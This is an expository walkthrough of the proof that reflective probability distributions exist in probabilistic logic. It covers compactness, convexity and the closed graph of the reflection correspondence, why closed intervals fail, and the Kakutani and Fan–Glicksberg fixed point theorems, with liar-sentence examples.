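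The same estimate shows that d(ℙₖ, ℙ) converges to 0 exactly when every coordinate ℙₖ(φₙ) converges to ℙ(φₙ). If the distance converges to 0, so does the difference at each φₙ, which is at most 2ⁿ times the distance. Conversely, suppose every coordinate converges. Given ε > 0, choose N so large that the sentences after φ_N contribute at most ε/2 to the distance. Only N coordinates remain, so their total contribution is below ε/2 for all sufficiently large k, and the distance is then below ε.

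The numerical distances depend on the order of the list, which is arbitrary. If we moved A to the hundredth place, its contribution would be close to zero. But the same sequences would still converge to the same limits, and the proof uses only these facts about convergence.

Because the cube has a metric, a subset is closed if it contains the limits of all its convergent sequences. A reader in the discussion under *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* pointed this out after first worrying about arguments that check only sequences, since in some topological spaces a set can contain all such limits and still not be closed.

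### 𝒜 is non-empty, convex and closed

T is consistent, so it has a completion. The distribution concentrated on that completion is coherent, so 𝒜 is not empty.

The set of coherent distributions is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture tℙ + (1 − t)ℚ, with t between 0 and 1, of any two of its points ℙ and ℚ. To see this, let μ and ν be the measures on completions corresponding to ℙ and ℚ. If a coin lands heads with probability t, and we draw a completion according to μ after heads and ν after tails, the probability that the completion contains φ is tℙ(φ) + (1 − t)ℚ(φ). The mixture is therefore coherent.

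The set 𝒜 is convex because membership requires only coherence, which mixing preserves. A reader objected to the draft's claim that this was clear, but the objection is correct only for the distributions that also satisfy the reflection condition. Suppose one reflective distribution gives φ probability 0.3 and another gives it 0.7. The first gives probability 1 to 0.2 < P('φ') < 0.4, and the second gives probability 1 to 0.6 < P('φ') < 0.8. Their equal mixture gives φ probability 0.5 but gives probability 0 to 0.4 < P('φ') < 0.6, so it is not reflective.

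A set in a metric space is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its points. Suppose that the coherent distributions ℙ₁, ℙ₂, … converge to ℙ. We can check the four rules from the previous section in turn:

- Every ℙₖ(φ) lies between 0 and 1, so its limit does too.
- Logical truths and axioms of T have the value 1 under every ℙₖ, and contradictions have the value 0. These values stay the same in the limit.
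- ℙₖ(φ) = ℙₖ(φ ∧ ψ) + ℙₖ(φ ∧ ¬ψ) for every k. All three numbers converge, so their limits satisfy the same equation.
- Equivalent sentences have equal values under every ℙₖ, and so they have equal limits.

The limit ℙ therefore obeys all four rules, and the random construction shows that it is coherent. Working from the definition of coherence alone would be harder, because each ℙₖ has its own measure on completions and we would have to show that some measure matches the limit.

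The argument works because each rule is an equation or a non-strict inequality between finitely many coordinates. A strict inequality can hold for every distribution in a sequence and fail in the limit. For example, if a coherent distribution P gives every sentence consistent with T a positive probability, and Q is concentrated on a single completion of T, then every mixture (1/k)P + (1 − 1/k)Q also gives all those sentences positive probability. As k grows, the mixtures converge to Q, which gives many of those sentences probability 0.

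### Compactness

In a metric space, a set is compact if every sequence of its points has a subsequence that converges to a point of the set. The interval from 0 to 1 is compact if it includes both endpoints. If we remove 0, the interval is no longer compact, because every subsequence of ½, ⅓, ¼, … converges to 0.

To prove that 𝒜 is compact, let ℙ₁, ℙ₂, ℙ₃, … be any sequence in it. The values at φ₁ all lie between 0 and 1, so at least one half of that interval contains ℙₙ(φ₁) for infinitely many n. We keep that half, cut it in two, and repeat. At each stage we pick a distribution whose value at φ₁ lies in the half we kept, always further along the sequence. This gives a subsequence S₁ whose values at φ₁ converge. The same procedure applied to S₁ and φ₂ gives a subsequence S₂ of S₁ whose values at φ₂ also converge. Continuing like this, we get a subsequence Sₙ for every n, each contained in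 the one before.

The diagonal sequence consists of the first term of S₁, the second term of S₂, and so on. We need it because the sequences Sₙ may have no distribution in common. From its nth term on, the diagonal sequence is a subsequence of Sₙ, so its values at φₙ converge. This holds for every n, so the diagonal sequence converges in every coordinate. Its limit belongs to 𝒜 because 𝒜 is closed.

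For example, let T be Peano arithmetic, and let ℙₖ give probability 1 to exactly the sentences that are true of the ordinary whole numbers when P has the value 1 at k and 0 at every other number. Call k the marked number. The sequence ℙ₁, ℙ₂, ℙ₃, … does not converge, because the probability of "the marked number is even" alternates between 0 and 1. That probability does converge along the subsequence ℙ₁, ℙ₂, ℙ₆, ℙ₂₄, …, whose marked numbers are the factorials, and so does the probability that the marked number is divisible by 3, by 4, or by any other fixed number. The probability of some other sentence may still oscillate, but the diagonal argument gives a further subsequence along which the probability of every sentence converges.

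The limit of that subsequence gives probability 1 to the sentence that some number is marked, but for each n = 0, 1, 2, … it gives probability 0 to the sentence that n is marked. The limit therefore violates Gaifman's condition, although every ℙₖ satisfies it. If the definition of coherence included Gaifman's condition, which concerns infinitely many coordinates at once, the space of coherent distributions would not be compact.

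*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, a step-by-step post on the draft, gets compactness from Tychonoff's theorem, which says that a product of compact spaces is compact, even if there are uncountably many of them. The theorem's general form depends on the axiom of choice. A commenter in the 2013 discussion noted that repeated pigeonholing, as in the halving step above, is enough for a countable product.

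The argument with sequences requires the set of sentences to be countable. The following counterexample for an uncountable set is adapted from *sequentially compact topological space*, an entry in the online mathematics encyclopedia nLab. Suppose there were a sentence φ_f for each infinite sequence f of 0s and 1s, and let the nth point of the cube have the value f(n) at φ_f. For any subsequence of these points, some f alternates between 0 and 1 along it, so the values at φ_f do not converge. By Tychonoff's theorem, this larger cube is still compact in the general sense, meaning that any collection of open sets that covers it has a finite subcollection that also covers it. In a metric space, compactness in this sense is equivalent to sequential compactness.

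### Measures on the Stone space

Benja Fallenstein remarked in the 2013 discussion that the draft's definitions were slightly unusual and related them to standard ones. The Stone space of T is the set of its completions, with a topology in which every set [φ] is open. Each [φ] is also closed, because the completions outside it form the open set [¬φ]. We can also identify a completion with the distribution concentrated on it, whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. Any limit of such points also has only 0 and 1 as coordinates, so the completions form a closed, and therefore compact, subset of 𝒜.

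The Borel sets of a space are the sets built from its open sets by taking complements and countable unions. Because there are only countably many sentences, every open set of completions is a countable union of sets [φ]. The measures in the definition of coherence are therefore defined on exactly the Borel sets, so 𝒜 is the set of Borel probability measures on the Stone space.

The four rules make probabilities add up only over finite divisions, and the previous section used the compactness theorem to extend this to infinite ones. Fallenstein took the same step using the compactness of the Stone space. If each of the sets [ψ₁], [ψ₂], … contains the next, and no completion belongs to all of them, then one of them must be empty. This can fail in spaces that are not compact. For example, no whole number belongs to all the sets {n, n + 1, n + 2, …}, but none of these sets is empty, and a finitely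 additive measure can give each of them probability 1.

Model theorists had studied spaces like 𝒜 before 2013. A Keisler measure is a finitely additive probability measure on formulas with a free variable x, whereas a coherent distribution assigns probabilities to sentences. According to *Radon measures in the Berkovich space and generically stable measures in ACVF* (2026), Keisler proved in 1987 that such measures extend to countably additive ones. *A Guide to NIP theories* (2012) treats the set of Keisler measures as a closed subset of a cube with the product topology, just as the 2013 proof treats 𝒜.

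Fallenstein also remarked that convergence in 𝒜 is the same as weak convergence, the usual notion for probability measures. Measures μ₁, μ₂, … converge weakly to μ if, for every open set U and every ε > 0, μₖ(U) > μ(U) − ε for all sufficiently large k. To prove the equivalence, first suppose that ℙₖ(φ) converges to ℙ(φ) for every φ. An open set U is a union of countably many non-overlapping sets [ψᵢ]. Finitely many of these account for all but ε/2 of μ(U), and for large k the total measure μₖ gives them is within ε/2 of the total μ gives them. So μₖ(U) > μ(U) − ε.

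Suppose now that the measures converge weakly. Since [φ] is open, lim inf ℙₖ(φ) ≥ ℙ(φ). The set [¬φ] is also open, so lim inf ℙₖ(¬φ) ≥ ℙ(¬φ), which is equivalent to lim sup ℙₖ(φ) ≤ ℙ(φ). Therefore ℙₖ(φ) converges to ℙ(φ).

Under weak convergence, an open set can lose probability in the limit, although a single sentence can't. In the example of the marked number, let U be the union of the sets [the marked number is n] for n = 0, 1, 2, …. Every ℙₖ gives U probability 1, but the limit gives it probability 0.

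### Stronger and weaker topologies

Under uniform convergence, the largest difference |ℙₖ(φ) − ℙ(φ)| over all sentences φ has to shrink to 0. The space would not be compact under this requirement. Any two different completions disagree about some sentence, where their values differ by 1, so a sequence of distinct completions has no uniformly convergent subsequence.

Under a weaker topology, distributions could converge even though the probabilities they assign to some sentences do not. For example, if we required convergence only at the sentences of L, two distributions that agree on L but disagree about sentences containing P would count as arbitrarily close, and a sequence could converge to both. The proof could not use this topology. If ℙₖ converges to ℙ and a < ℙ(φ) < b, the proof requires a < ℙₖ(φ) < b for all large k, even when φ contains P.

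If one topology on a set is compact, and a weaker one separates any two points by disjoint open sets, then the two topologies are the same. (The nLab entry proves a counterpart for sequences.) So no strictly stronger topology on 𝒜 is compact, and no strictly weaker one separates points in this way.

### Why completions alone are not enough

The set of completions is compact but not convex. If φ belongs to one completion and not to another, their equal mixture gives φ probability ½, whereas a completion gives every sentence probability 0 or 1.

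Finite mixtures of completions approximate every point of 𝒜 arbitrarily closely. Given a coherent ℙ and a number N, only finitely many combinations of yes-or-no answers to φ₁, …, φ_N have positive probability under ℙ. For each of these, we choose one completion consistent with those answers and weight it by the combination's probability under ℙ. The mixture agrees with ℙ on the first N sentences, so its distance from ℙ is at most 2⁻ᴺ. For the two sentences A and B in the earlier table, this takes four completions, with weights 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4.

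𝒜 is therefore the smallest closed convex set that contains all the completions. *Dependent measures in independent theories* (2021) states the corresponding fact for a kind of Keisler measure. Kakutani's theorem requires a convex set, so the proof can apply it to 𝒜 but not to the set of completions.

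## The map from a distribution to the distributions that describe it

L′ has a symbol for probabilities, so we can use its sentences to describe any given distribution. The reflection axioms of ℙ, written R(ℙ), are all the sentences

a < P('φ') < b

for which φ is a sentence of L′, a and b are rational, and a < ℙ(φ) < b is true. If ℙ(φ) = 0.7, then R(ℙ) contains 0.69 < P('φ') < 0.71 and 0 < P('φ') < 5, but not 0.7 < P('φ') < 0.8.

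R(ℙ) contains only the interval sentences to which the reflection condition assigns probability 1, not the condition itself. One reader in the discussion under *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* at first took the condition for an axiom of the formal language.

We now send each ℙ in 𝒜 to the set of coherent distributions that are certain of all its reflection axioms:

f(ℙ) = {ℚ in 𝒜 : ℚ(ρ) = 1 for every sentence ρ in R(ℙ)}.

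Mathematicians call a map from points to sets of points a correspondence. A fixed point of f is a distribution ℙ that belongs to f(ℙ). By the definition of f, ℙ belongs to f(ℙ) if and only if ℙ is coherent and ℙ(a < P('φ') < b) = 1 whenever a < ℙ(φ) < b. The second requirement is the reflection condition, so the fixed points of f are the reflective distributions.

A distribution in f(ℙ) describes ℙ correctly but may assign different probabilities than ℙ does. Suppose T leaves the sentence φ of L undecided and ℙ(φ) = 0.7. Then some ℚ in f(ℙ) gives φ probability 0 but still gives probability 1 to 0.69 < P('φ') < 0.71.

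No ℚ describes two different distributions. If ℙ₁(φ) < ℙ₂(φ) for some φ, let c be a rational number between the two values. A distribution in both f(ℙ₁) and f(ℙ₂) would give probability 1 to both P('φ') < c and P('φ') > c, which is impossible. Many coherent distributions describe no distribution. One example is the distribution in the earlier table with A and B, which gives A a probability below 1, whereas every member of any f(ℙ) gives A probability 1.

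Kakutani's theorem requires that each set f(ℙ) be non-empty and convex, and that the graph of f be closed.

### Every distribution has a correct description

To show that f(ℙ) is not empty, we look for a completion of T that contains R(ℙ). By the compactness theorem of first-order logic, it is enough to show that T is consistent with every finite subset of R(ℙ).

Let F be a finite subset of R(ℙ), and let M be a model of T in the language L. F mentions P('φ') for only finitely many sentences φ. For each of them, F contains finitely many open intervals, and ℙ(φ) lies in all of them. So ℙ(φ) is above the largest of the lower endpoints and below the smallest of the upper ones. Between these two endpoints we can pick a rational number r_φ. For example, let ℙ(φ) = 1/√2, which is about 0.7071, and let F contain

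0.6 < P('φ') < 0.72 and 0.69 < P('φ') < 0.8.

Any rational between 0.69 and 0.72 will do, such as 0.7.

We now add P to the model, giving it the value r_φ at the code number of each sentence φ mentioned in F and the value 0 everywhere else. Different sentences have different code numbers, so these choices cannot conflict. Every sentence in F is then true. The axioms of T remain true because they do not contain P and we have not changed the meaning of any other symbol.

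This works even if φ is a liar sentence, because F restricts the value of P at φ's code number but does not require φ to be true or false. If φ contains P, the values we choose for P may determine whether φ is true in the enlarged model, and either outcome is acceptable.

By compactness, T together with R(ℙ) is consistent, so it has a completion C. The distribution ℚ concentrated on C is coherent and gives every sentence in R(ℙ) probability 1. Therefore ℚ belongs to f(ℙ).

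The proof considers finite parts of R(ℙ) because a single choice of rational values might not satisfy all of it. For example, if ℙ(φ) = 1/√2, then R(ℙ) requires P('φ') to lie in every open interval with rational endpoints around 1/√2, and no rational number does. If T is Peano arithmetic, the ordinary whole numbers provide only rational values for P('φ'), so a model of T and R(ℙ) must contain "non-standard" numbers. In such a model, P('φ') differs from 1/√2 by less than every ordinary positive rational.

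The post *reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* uses a different symbol, a relation between three numbers a, 'φ' and b that expresses a < P('φ') < b without needing a name for the value of P('φ'). We can therefore interpret the relation over the ordinary whole numbers as holding exactly when a < ℙ(φ) < b, which makes all of R(ℙ) true. With this relation, every ℙ has a description concentrated on a completion that is true of the ordinary whole numbers, as long as T is also true of them.

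A reflective ℙ can't be such a description, because the same post proves that a reflective ℙ gives probability 0 to any set of these completions. For example, a reflective ℙ gives probability 1 to the sentence G for which G ⇔ P('G') < 1. In the interpretation just given, the relation does not hold for −1, 'G' and 1, because ℙ(G) is not below 1. G is therefore false there, and the resulting ℚ has ℚ(G) = 0. Both ℙ and ℚ belong to f(ℙ).

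### Mixtures of correct descriptions

Let ℚ₁ and ℚ₂ belong to f(ℙ), and let t be a number between 0 and 1. The mixture tℚ₁ + (1 − t)ℚ₂ is coherent because 𝒜 is convex. It gives each sentence in R(ℙ) the probability t · 1 + (1 − t) · 1 = 1, so it also belongs to f(ℙ). Therefore, f(ℙ) is convex.

The reader who objected in 2013 that convexity was not clear had a different set in mind. He fixed one sentence φ and one interval from a to b, and plotted each distribution as a point in a square, with coordinates

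x = ℙ(φ) and y = ℙ(a < P('φ') < b).

The reflection condition for this φ and this interval allows every point with x ≤ a, every point with x ≥ b, and, when a < x < b, only the points with y = 1. This region is not convex. If a = 0.4 and b = 0.6, it contains (0.3, 0) and (0.7, 0) but not their midpoint (0.5, 0).

He granted that this did not settle the matter, since non-convex sets can have a convex intersection. Here the intersection, which is the set of reflective distributions, is not convex either. The previous section's calculation with the probabilities 0.3 and 0.7 works for any two different reflective distributions, because they assign different probabilities to some sentence and a mixture assigns it a probability strictly between the two.

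Two different distributions can be reflective over the same theory T. If T leaves a sentence φ of L undecided, we can apply the main theorem once to T with φ as an extra axiom and once to T with ¬φ. Both resulting distributions are also reflective over T, and they give φ the probabilities 1 and 0 respectively.

The proof avoids the problem because f involves two distributions, ℙ and ℚ. In the square, x now comes from ℙ and y from ℚ. Mixing members of f(ℙ) leaves ℙ unchanged, so x stays fixed. If x lies between a and b, ℚ must have y = 1, and otherwise there is no condition on ℚ. In either case, the allowed distributions ℚ form a convex set. Mixing two reflective distributions, however, can also change x, and the mixture may then have to satisfy reflection axioms that neither of them had to satisfy.

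Kakutani's theorem does not require the set of fixed points to be convex.

### The graph of f is closed

The graph of f is the set of pairs (ℙ, ℚ) with ℚ in f(ℙ). Suppose ℙₙ converges to ℙ, ℚₙ converges to ℚ, and each ℚₙ is in f(ℙₙ). We have to show that ℚ is in f(ℙ).

Since 𝒜 is closed, ℚ is coherent. Now take any sentence a < P('φ') < b in R(ℙ). Then a < ℙ(φ) < b. Since these inequalities are strict and ℙₙ(φ) converges to ℙ(φ), we have a < ℙₙ(φ) < b for all large enough n. For these n, the sentence is in R(ℙₙ), so ℚₙ gives it probability 1. These probabilities converge to the probability that ℚ gives the sentence, so ℚ also gives it probability 1. This holds for every sentence in R(ℙ), so ℚ is in f(ℙ).

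How far along the sequence we have to go depends on the sentence. If ℙₙ(φ) = 0.7 + 1/(10n), the sentence 0.69 < P('φ') < 0.71 belongs to R(ℙₙ) once n is above 10, but 0.6999 < P('φ') < 0.7001 belongs to it only once n is above 1,000. There may be no point after which R(ℙₙ) always contains all of R(ℙ). The proof doesn't need one, because convergence in 𝒜 is defined one sentence at a time.

A commenter on the draft suggested using convergent sequences in this way to prove that the graph is closed. The draft's author agreed that this proof was cleaner and adopted it.

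When every ℙₙ is the same distribution ℙ, the result implies that f(ℙ) contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its elements, so each set f(ℙ) is closed. Since 𝒜 is compact, f(ℙ) is compact too.

### What closed intervals would change

Yudkowsky's group had tried closed intervals without success. To see which part of the proof breaks, we define a second correspondence, f_c. Let R_c(ℙ) contain every sentence a ≤ P('φ') ≤ b for which a ≤ ℙ(φ) ≤ b, and let f_c(ℙ) be the set of coherent distributions that give every sentence in R_c(ℙ) probability 1.

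The sets f_c(ℙ) are still non-empty. If ℙ(φ) is rational, we can let P have that value at 'φ'. If ℙ(φ) is irrational, it cannot equal a rational endpoint, so it lies strictly inside every interval that contains it, and we can choose a nearby rational as before. The sets are also convex, for the same reason as before.

However, the graph is not closed. Let φ be a sentence that T leaves undecided, let C be a completion containing φ, and let D be one containing ¬φ. Let ℙₙ put weight ½ − 1/(2n) on C and the rest on D. The values ℙₙ(φ) are 0, ¼, ⅓, ⅜, … and rise towards a = ½ without reaching it. The limit ℙ is the equal mixture of C and D, so ℙ(φ) = ½.

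Choose some ℚₙ in f_c(ℙₙ) for each n. Because 𝒜 is compact, a subsequence of these distributions converges to some ℚ. Each ℚₙ gives probability 1 to P('φ') ≤ ½ − 1/(2n), and therefore probability 0 to

½ ≤ P('φ') ≤ 1.

The limit ℚ also gives this sentence probability 0, but the sentence belongs to R_c(ℙ) because ½ ≤ ℙ(φ) ≤ 1. So ℚ is not in f_c(ℙ), although it is a limit of correct descriptions of distributions that converge to ℙ.

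This sequence causes no difficulty with open intervals, because any open interval that contains ½ also contains the values just below it. For example, R(ℙ) contains the sentence 0.49 < P('φ') < 0.51, and so does R(ℙₙ) for every n above 50.

The liar sentence G, defined by G ⇔ P('G') < 0.5, shows how the failure removes the fixed point. The table lists the values that members of f(ℙ) and f_c(ℙ) can assign to G.

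| ℙ(G) | ℚ(G) for ℚ in f(ℙ) | ℚ(G) for ℚ in f_c(ℙ) |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| exactly 0.5 | any value from 0 to 1 | 0 |
| above 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

For the middle row under f, the sentences in R(ℙ) about G allow P('G') to be slightly below 0.5, which makes G true, or exactly 0.5, which makes G false. By compactness, each option has a completion, and mixtures of the two can give G any probability from 0 to 1. Under f_c, the sentence 0.5 ≤ P('G') ≤ 0.5 must have probability 1, so G must have probability 0.

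A fixed point requires ℚ(G) = ℙ(G). The middle row allows this under f, with both values equal to 0.5, but no row allows it under f_c.

The table also shows why applying f repeatedly may not reach a fixed point. If ℙ(G) = 0.2, every distribution that describes ℙ gives G probability 1, every distribution that describes one of those gives it 0, and the values alternate forever, as the liar sentence's truth value does in the revision theory of truth.

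Suppose we require only that ℙ assign probability 1 to a ≤ P('φ') ≤ b, instead of a < P('φ') < b, whenever a < ℙ(φ) < b. This requirement is equivalent to the original. If a < ℙ(φ) < b, we can pick rationals a′ and b′ with a < a′ < ℙ(φ) < b′ < b. Then ℙ assigns probability 1 to a′ ≤ P('φ') ≤ b′, which implies a < P('φ') < b.

The reverse combination, with a closed interval in the condition and an open one in the sentence, would leave every distribution without a description. Every coherent distribution gives 0 = 0 probability 1, so taking a = b = 1 would require a description to assign probability 1 to the contradiction 1 < P('0 = 0') < 1.

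### Axioms that mention P

The proof that f(ℙ) is non-empty depends on our freedom to choose the values of P. If T contained the axiom P('0 = 0') < 0.5, it could still be consistent, and coherent distributions would still exist. But every coherent ℙ would assign probability 1 to 0 = 0, so the reflection axioms for ℙ would contradict T and f(ℙ) would always be empty. The theorem therefore starts with a theory in L, which has no axioms about P.

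Benja Fallenstein pointed out a drawback of this restriction. In Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the comprehension axioms state that the members of any given set that satisfy a given condition form a set. There is one axiom for each condition expressible in the language. If T is a theory in L, it has these axioms only for conditions without P. Given a set A of sentences, T therefore has no axiom that provides the set of members of A with probability above ½. Fallenstein expected this to leave subtle gaps when people applied the theorem.

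Fallenstein's remedy was to allow axioms in L′ as long as f(ℙ) stays non-empty. The first suggestion was to require T to be consistent with each possible reflection axiom. Fallenstein soon saw that this is too weak, because T might contain an axiom stating that two reflection axioms are not both true. For example, let α and β be two undecided sentences of L, and let T contain the axiom

not (0.4 < P('α') < 0.6 and 0.4 < P('β') < 0.6).

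T can be consistent with each interval sentence separately but inconsistent with the two together. In that case, if ℙ gives both α and β probability 0.5, R(ℙ) contains both sentences, so f(ℙ) is empty.

The revised condition is that T must be consistent with all of R(ℙ) taken together, for every coherent distribution ℙ. T must also be consistent, because an inconsistent T has no coherent distributions and would satisfy the revised condition trivially. The rest of the proof stays the same, because the arguments for convexity and the closed graph do not depend on which axioms T contains.

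To show that set theory with P allowed in its axioms meets the condition, Fallenstein proposed taking a standard model (one whose membership relation is the real one) and letting P denote ℙ itself. All of R(ℙ) is then true. If ℙ is a set in the model, the comprehension axioms also hold, because a condition that mentions P is an ordinary condition about that set. Christiano agreed that this looked like it would work.

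Assuming that such a model exists is stronger than assuming that set theory is consistent, but the argument with finite parts does not require it. In that argument, we choose rational values for P at finitely many code numbers and set P to 0 elsewhere. We can define such a function in L by listing those values. Any condition that contains P is then equivalent, in that model, to a condition without P, which the original axioms already cover. The same reasoning lets us use P in the induction axioms of Peano arithmetic.

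Some axioms about P also meet Fallenstein's condition, such as the statement that P obeys the four rules for coherent distributions over set theory. If P denotes a coherent ℙ in a suitable standard model, this statement is true there, along with all of R(ℙ). The theorem then yields a reflective distribution that assigns probability 1 to the coherence of P. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* mentions that such distributions exist but omits the proof.

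The reflection condition, written as an axiom about P, does not qualify. The axiom would state that whenever a < P('φ') < b, P has the value 1 at the code number of a < P('φ') < b. If ℙ is coherent but not reflective, then R(ℙ) contains some sentence ρ with ℙ(ρ) < 1 and a sentence stating that P('ρ') is below some rational less than 1. The axiom would require P('ρ') = 1, contradicting that second sentence.

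Christiano's own example of an axiom that needs more care came from set theory without the usual restriction on comprehension. Unrestricted comprehension provides a set for every condition, and it leads to Russell's paradox. If S is the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, then S is a member of itself exactly when it is not. A probabilistic version would require only equal probabilities, so that for every x

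P('x ∈ S') = P('x ∉ x').

Substituting S for x gives P('S ∈ S') = P('S ∉ S'). For a coherent distribution that describes itself correctly, both values must be ½. If a coherent ℙ gives S ∈ S probability 0.9, its reflection axioms put P('S ∈ S') near 0.9 and P('S ∉ S') near 0.1, which contradicts this equation. T is therefore inconsistent with R(ℙ) for most ℙ.

One could try to run the proof on a smaller space that contains only distributions with ℙ(S ∈ S) = ½. The distributions that describe them would then have to belong to that space too. A distribution concentrated on a single completion never does, because it gives S ∈ S probability 0 or 1. Proving non-emptiness would therefore require finding suitable mixtures instead, and doing so for the sets that correspond to all other conditions at the same time.

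Christiano thought that this could be done but saw no way to fit the work into the paper. Fallenstein replied that the proposal had been only about ordinary, restricted comprehension. Yudkowsky wrote in his post that the unrestricted version was at an even earlier stage than the rest and might well not work out. When MIRI announced the draft, it said that another paper, on applying the result to set theory, was forthcoming.

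## Kakutani's theorem and the fixed point

To finish the existence proof, we need a theorem that guarantees f has a fixed point. Christiano and his co-authors used one that extends a theorem by L. E. J. Brouwer about ordinary functions, which take each point to a single point instead of a set.

### From functions to correspondences

Let K be a non-empty, compact and convex set in n-dimensional space, and let h be a continuous function from K to itself. By Brouwer's theorem, some x in K satisfies h(x) = x. When K is the interval from 0 to 1, this follows from the intermediate value theorem, because h(x) − x is at least 0 at x = 0 and at most 0 at x = 1, so it equals 0 somewhere on the interval. The theorem is much harder to prove in higher dimensions. Without its conditions, there may be no fixed point. For example, a quarter turn about the centre moves every point of a ring, which is not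 convex, and the function x + 1 moves every point of the number line, which is not compact.

A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* described an example of the one-dimensional case from electronics. The commenter had connected the output of a NOT gate, which turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0, back to its input, half expecting it to oscillate. The voltage settled somewhere between the two levels. A real gate's output voltage varies continuously with its input voltage, so by Brouwer's theorem there is an input voltage for which the output voltage is the same.

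In 1941 Shizuo Kakutani extended Brouwer's theorem to correspondences. Let K be as before and let Γ be a correspondence that sends each point of K to a non-empty convex subset of K. If the graph of Γ is closed, then some x in K belongs to Γ(x). As Border notes in *Fixed point theorems for correspondences* (2010), a function is a correspondence whose sets each contain one point, so Brouwer's theorem is the single-valued case. Because K is compact, a function from K to K has a closed graph exactly when it is continuous.

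### Infinitely many dimensions

The 2013 draft cited Kakutani's theorem, which applies to finite-dimensional spaces, but 𝒜 has infinitely many coordinates, one for each sentence of L′. A reader pointed this out in a list of nitpicks and said it was probably not a real problem, but recommended citing Irving Glicksberg or Ky Fan instead and checking the extra hypotheses in their versions. Another reader found the required statement in Corollary 17.55 of the textbook *Infinite Dimensional Analysis* by Charalambos Aliprantis and Kim Border.

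Fan and Glicksberg both published the extension in 1952. Glicksberg wanted it for games in which players choose from infinitely many strategies (*A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, 1952). The theorem keeps Kakutani's conditions on K and Γ but allows K to lie in any locally convex Hausdorff topological vector space. In such a space, we can add points and multiply them by numbers, both continuously. Any two distinct points have neighbourhoods that do not overlap (Hausdorff), and every neighbourhood of 0 contains a convex one (locally convex).

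For 𝒜, the surrounding space is ℝ^L′, the set of all assignments of real numbers to sentences, with the product topology. Two different assignments disagree about some sentence, and two non-overlapping intervals for its value separate them. A basic neighbourhood of 0 contains the assignments whose values at finitely many sentences are between −ε and ε, and mixing two such assignments gives another. So both extra hypotheses hold. The previous sections proved the rest:

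| Hypothesis | Why it holds |
|---|---|
| 𝒜 is non-empty | T has a completion |
| 𝒜 is convex | mixtures of coherent distributions are coherent |
| 𝒜 is compact | every sequence in it has a convergent subsequence, and 𝒜 is closed |
| f(ℙ) is non-empty | T is consistent with every finite part of R(ℙ) |
| f(ℙ) is convex | mixing keeps probability 1 at 1 |
| the graph of f is closed | the intervals in the reflection condition are open |

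Therefore some ℙ in 𝒜 belongs to f(ℙ). The fixed points of f are the reflective distributions, so this proves the theorem.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, cite Fan's version for a closely related proof about programs that ask questions about one another.

Compactness may look like a technicality here, but there is a natural set of coherent distributions where it is the only hypothesis that fails, and f has no fixed point there. Let T be Peano arithmetic, and keep only the distributions that satisfy Gaifman's condition, which form a convex set that is not compact. To make sure that every distribution still has a description in this set, replace the function symbol P by the relation symbol from the previous section, with an axiom that P('φ') never lies in two disjoint intervals. The restricted correspondence has non-empty convex values and a closed graph.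 Now use the diagonal lemma to get a sentence H with

H ⇔ for some whole number n ≥ 1, −1 < P('H') < 1 − 1/n.

Suppose ℙ is reflective. If ℙ(H) were below 1, it would also be below 1 − 1/n for some n. By reflection, −1 < P('H') < 1 − 1/n would then have probability 1. Since this inequality implies H, ℙ(H) would be 1, a contradiction. Hence ℙ(H) = 1. Reflection then gives probability 1 to 1 − 1/n < P('H') < 2 for every n, so each of the inequalities −1 < P('H') < 1 − 1/n has probability 0. Under Gaifman's condition, the statement that at least one of them holds would also have probability 0. That statement is H, which has probability 1, so no reflective distribution satisfies Gaifman's condition.

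### The liar sentence in one coordinate

We can draw what f does to a single liar sentence. Let G ⇔ P('G') < 0.3, and consider only the probabilities x = ℙ(G) and y = ℚ(G), where ℚ is any distribution in f(ℙ). Let f_G(x) be the set of values that y can take:

- If x < 0.3, then f_G(x) = {1}, because ℚ is certain that P('G') < 0.3.
- If x > 0.3, then f_G(x) = {0}, because ℚ is certain that P('G') > 0.3.
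- If x = 0.3, then f_G(x) is the whole interval [0, 1].

The last case works as it did for the liar sentence with threshold 0.5 in the previous section.

In the unit square, the graph runs along the top edge from x = 0 to x = 0.3, drops straight down to the bottom edge, and continues along it to x = 1. A fixed point is a point where the graph meets the diagonal y = x. The only one is (0.3, 0.3), on the vertical part.

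We could try to avoid correspondences by picking one ℚ from f(ℙ) for each ℙ, which would give a function s from 𝒜 to 𝒜. If s were continuous, it would have a fixed point by Andrey Tychonoff's 1935 extension of Brouwer's theorem to infinite-dimensional spaces of this kind.

No choice of s is continuous. Let C be a completion of T that contains G and let D be one that contains ¬G. For each t between 0 and 1, let ℙ_t be the mixture with weight t on C and 1 − t on D, so that ℙ_t(G) = t. As t increases, ℙ_t moves continuously through 𝒜, but s(ℙ_t) gives G probability 1 for every t below 0.3 and probability 0 for every t above it. So s is discontinuous at t = 0.3, whatever value we choose there.

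A discontinuous s may have no fixed point. Suppose that whenever ℙ(G) = 0.3, we pick a description in which P('G') is exactly 0.3. Then s(ℙ) gives G probability 0, and s never gives G the same probability that ℙ does. We could instead pick a description with ℚ(G) = 0.3, but to do this for every sentence at once, we would already have to know a reflective distribution.

The picture also shows why the probabilities 0 and 1 alone are not enough, because f_G sends 0 to 1 and 1 to 0. Kakutani's theorem does not apply to the set {0, 1}, which is not convex. If ℙ can instead be any coherent distribution but each description has to be concentrated on a single completion, the only values left at x = 0.3 are 0 and 1. The graph is still closed, but its vertical part has shrunk to its two endpoints and the diagonal passes between them, so there is no fixed point.

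### Why Kakutani's theorem holds

We can approximate f_G by continuous functions, even though we cannot pick values continuously from the sets f_G(x). We divide the interval from 0 to 1 into m equal parts and choose a value in f_G(x) at each division point x. Joining neighbouring values by straight lines gives a continuous function hₘ.

With m = 4, the division points are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the chosen values are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. So h₄ falls in a straight line from 1 at x = 0.25 to 0 at x = 0.5, and it meets the diagonal at 0.4. With finer divisions the line gets steeper and the fixed points converge to 0.3, although not every step brings them closer:

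| Parts | Fixed point of hₘ |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 |
| 16 | 0.2941 |
| 64 | 0.3077 |
| 256 | 0.2996 |

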